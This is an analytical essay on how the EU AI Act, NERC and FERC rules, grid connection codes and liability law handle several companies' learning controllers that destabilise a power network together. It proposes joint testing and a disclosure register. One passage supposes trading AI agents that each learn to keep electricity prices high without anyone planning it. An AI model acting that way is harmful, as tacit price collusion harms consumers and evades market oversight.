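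For example, three companies' batteries might share a local network, each with a learning controller from a different supplier. Each controller has passed its own certification, but together they overcorrect and make the voltage swing, as in the earlier worked example. This raises the questions of who should have tested them together, who needs the data to find the cause, who has to disconnect a battery, and who has to pay for the damage.

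### When a controller counts as high-risk

The EU's AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems. These include AI used as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people's health and safety or property. A recital, which explains the law but is not binding, describes safety components more narrowly, as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not needed for the infrastructure to function, such as water pressure monitors.

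An AI system that disconnects an overloaded transformer therefore probably counts. The three battery controllers are harder to classify, because regulating voltage is part of running the network, yet their failure could damage equipment. Software that only bids in a market probably falls outside the definition, even though withholding supply can also cause a shortage.

The provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable training data, keep technical documentation and make human oversight possible. The system must record events automatically and be accurate, robust and secure. For infrastructure, the provider assesses its own compliance, so an outside body may not have checked a "certified" system.

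The company that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, must follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities.

The provider must document how its system interacts with other AI systems, where applicable, and must analyze those interactions "where relevant" when it monitors the system after sale. But the Act does not entitle the provider to a rival's software or logs, which it would need for a useful analysis. The Act also allows a system to keep learning without a new assessment if the provider specified the changes in advance, so three controllers could adapt to one another for years without anyone reassessing them as a group.

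None of these high-risk duties applies yet. Amendments known as the Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that they moved the start date for infrastructure and other stand-alone uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, the duties start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Systems already in use before the duties start are generally covered only after a significant change in design. A private utility could therefore install a controller in November 2027 and run it outside these rules until it made such a change.

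South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, similarly classes an AI system in fields such as energy supply and drinking water as "high-impact" if the system could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights. Companies must manage risks, arrange human oversight and keep records for each high-impact system.

### American guidance and standards

The United States has official advice on AI controllers, but its new binding rules concern the electricity that data centres use. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published the advice in December 2025 as *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, one of nine agencies from seven countries to do so. Operational technology means the systems that control physical equipment.

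The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved in the decision, and warn that problems can escalate before staff notice them. Owners should test AI away from the live system, log its decisions, and be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Suppliers should disclose any AI in their products and let the customer switch it off. The agencies also say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions".

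This is sensible advice for one owner. In the battery case, all three owners could follow it and still miss the problem, because each would test only its own equipment. Human approval would not help much either if the voltage swings within seconds.

NERC's recent rules on large loads deal more directly with group behaviour. Its *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert from May, set out seven actions for grid companies. One was to identify faults after which the combined loss of data-centre demand would break planning limits. Companies had to report their progress by 3 August, but faced no penalty for not taking the actions.

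On 16 July, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity, issued *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026). The order requires NERC to file mandatory standards for "computational loads", such as data centres and cryptocurrency mines, by 31 December and a plan for further standards by 1 March 2027. The order binds NERC, but the standards will bind data centres only once FERC approves them. The draft standards passed their final ballot in October, according to Patel's *NERC Reliability Standards for Data Centers and Crypto Loads Pass Final Ballot* (2026). NERC submitted its proposals to FERC in November, according to Patel's *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (2026).

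*NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026) summarises the August draft rules for ERCOT, the Texas grid operator. They cover sites of at least 50 megawatts connected at 100 kilovolts or more. Grid planners would have to study each new site and any significant change to a site. Owners would have to tell planners how the site disconnects, rides through a disturbance and recovers, and update this information at least every 13 months. They would also have to install recorders and follow the grid operator's instructions.

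The drafts do not specify the depth or duration of the voltage dips a site must withstand, although the Virginia events occurred because sites disconnected too early. NERC's working group proposed a separate standard for this in August. PJM filed its own requirements in November without waiting for that standard, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*.

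These standards would apply to both fixed rules and learned policies because they concern what a site does to the grid, so a site could not easily avoid them by relabelling its software. A planner can easily add a rule such as "switch to backup after three dips in a minute" to a simulation, but an operator whose site is run by a neural network may have no such setting to report. If a supplier retrains its policy every month, a yearly description could be a dozen versions out of date. The drafts let planners decide which changes require a new study, and planners could include retraining.

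### Connection codes already cover groups

A connection code sets the conditions that equipment must meet to join a grid. The EU's 2016 code for generators addresses the problem behind Germany's 50.2 hertz rule by requiring generators to reduce their output gradually once the frequency passes a threshold between 50.2 and 50.5 hertz. For the smallest generators, the grid operator may instead allow disconnection at randomised frequencies, ideally spread evenly. Randomising the thresholds only helps when it is done across a group of generators.

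The EU's 2016 code for high-voltage direct-current links goes further by letting the grid operator require a study when several converter stations or other equipment are electrically close. The study must show that they will not disturb one another. The owner of the new link normally carries it out and must make any changes it shows are needed. The other parties must supply data and models, which the grid operator collects and passes on.

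| Question | AI Act, from December 2027 | NERC's August drafts | EU code for direct-current links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the group? | Nobody before use | Grid planners study each new or changed site | The new link's owner, if the grid operator requires it |
| Who sees the data? | Each company sees its own; authorities can request it | Planners and grid operators | The grid operator and whoever runs the study |
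| Who can stop a device? | Its user, or the authorities, even if it complies with the Act | The site's owner, on the grid operator's instructions | The grid operator can refuse permission to operate |
| Who pays for damage? | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

The code for direct-current links is the best model for joint testing, but it would not apply to the three batteries. The 2016 generator code, which excludes most storage, would not apply either, and NERC's drafts cover only large computing sites. National or local connection rules might apply, and a local network operator can usually disconnect equipment that endangers its network.

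Grid codes also have to set the right limits and be followed, and there were problems with both before the Iberian blackout. A study of how devices interact stays valid only while the devices behave as they did in the study, so controllers that keep learning can invalidate it.

### Who is liable?

In the worked example, three controllers were unstable together but any two were stable. If the batteries behave the same way, disconnecting any one of them would end the swings, and each owner could truthfully say that the network was stable when their battery ran alone or with only one of the others. A court that asked whether the damage would have happened without a particular controller would answer no for all three.

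The EU's new product liability rules, which explicitly cover software, help some victims of defective products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the product's ability to keep learning and the foreseeable effects of other products connected to it. If several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them. But only people can claim, not companies, and damage to property used exclusively for work is excluded. A family with a ruined refrigerator might have a case, while a factory that lost a day's production would have to rely on a contract or another branch of national law. In the United States, liability depends mostly on state law, contracts and the local utility's terms.

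Responsibility is clearer in electricity trading. FERC's enforcement staff said in guidance published on 19 November 2026 that using AI is no defence against a charge of market manipulation, according to a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026). A company is responsible for trades that its AI directed. Manipulation still requires intent, which FERC would judge partly from how people trained and monitored the software. Intent could be hard to prove if several companies' agents each learned to keep prices high without anyone planning it.

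FERC's staff also recommend regular back-testing, or running a trading strategy on past market data. This can expose a strategy that is manipulative on its own. But like other tests on recorded data, it cannot show whether rival agents would learn to raise their own bids in response.

### Proposals for joint testing

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework published in August and funded by the Australian government, separates three situations to help work out who can act. One organisation may govern all the agents, several organisations may share an environment under agreed rules, or agents may meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. As agents move from the first situation towards the last, their owners can control less of the risk alone.

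The three batteries are closest to the middle situation, because every owner has accepted the network's connection terms. Those terms would be a natural place to require joint testing. This suggestion extends the framework, which concerns language-model agents and makes no policy recommendations. Reid and colleagues say only that the framework may also suit narrower reinforcement learning systems.

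RAND researchers Van Soest, Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues (2024) recommend in *The use of AI for improving energy security* that regulators build test environments for AI in the electricity system, and that energy companies tell regulators which AI they intend to deploy. They found through modelling that combining AI applications would not necessarily improve energy security in every respect, which is a reason to test combinations as well as single products. CSIS also supports test environments, and wants the US standards institute NIST to lead work on common methods for validating grid AI.

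The AI Act requires each EU country to have at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting for testing AI, in operation by 2 August 2027, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). Suppliers could use a sandbox to test their systems together, but they do not have to enter one.

Cost is an obvious objection to joint testing. If 20 suppliers each update their software monthly, testing after every update would require 240 joint tests a year. Testing all the latest versions together every three months would require only four. Regulators could also exempt small groups of devices, where a group includes all devices with the same supplier or policy.

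Suppliers also have reason to keep their policies secret from competitors. They could give the grid operator sealed copies that it can run but not read. A joint test would then show whether the controllers oscillate as a group, though perhaps not why. Collecting everyone's models in one place is risky, since CISA and its partners warn that attackers could use centralised operational data to plan more precise attacks. If rival electricity sellers saw one another's bidding software during a test, they might also find it easier to collude.

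Testing every three months could delay an urgent security fix, so suppliers would need an exception, perhaps limited at first to a small group of devices. Slow approval could also keep useful tools off the grid, and CSIS is concerned that American utilities already adopt AI slowly. Writing the rules also takes time. FERC ordered new standards for inverter-connected equipment such as solar farms in 2023, and NERC submitted the second of three sets in November 2025, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026).

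Disclosure would be quicker and cheaper. A confidential register could list which controller, software version and supplier each large group of devices uses, and how much power the group controls. The network operator could then see that three learning controllers shared one cable, and regulators could add up how many megawatts depended on the same policy before a single update changed every controller using it. The register would not show whether the three batteries were stable together.
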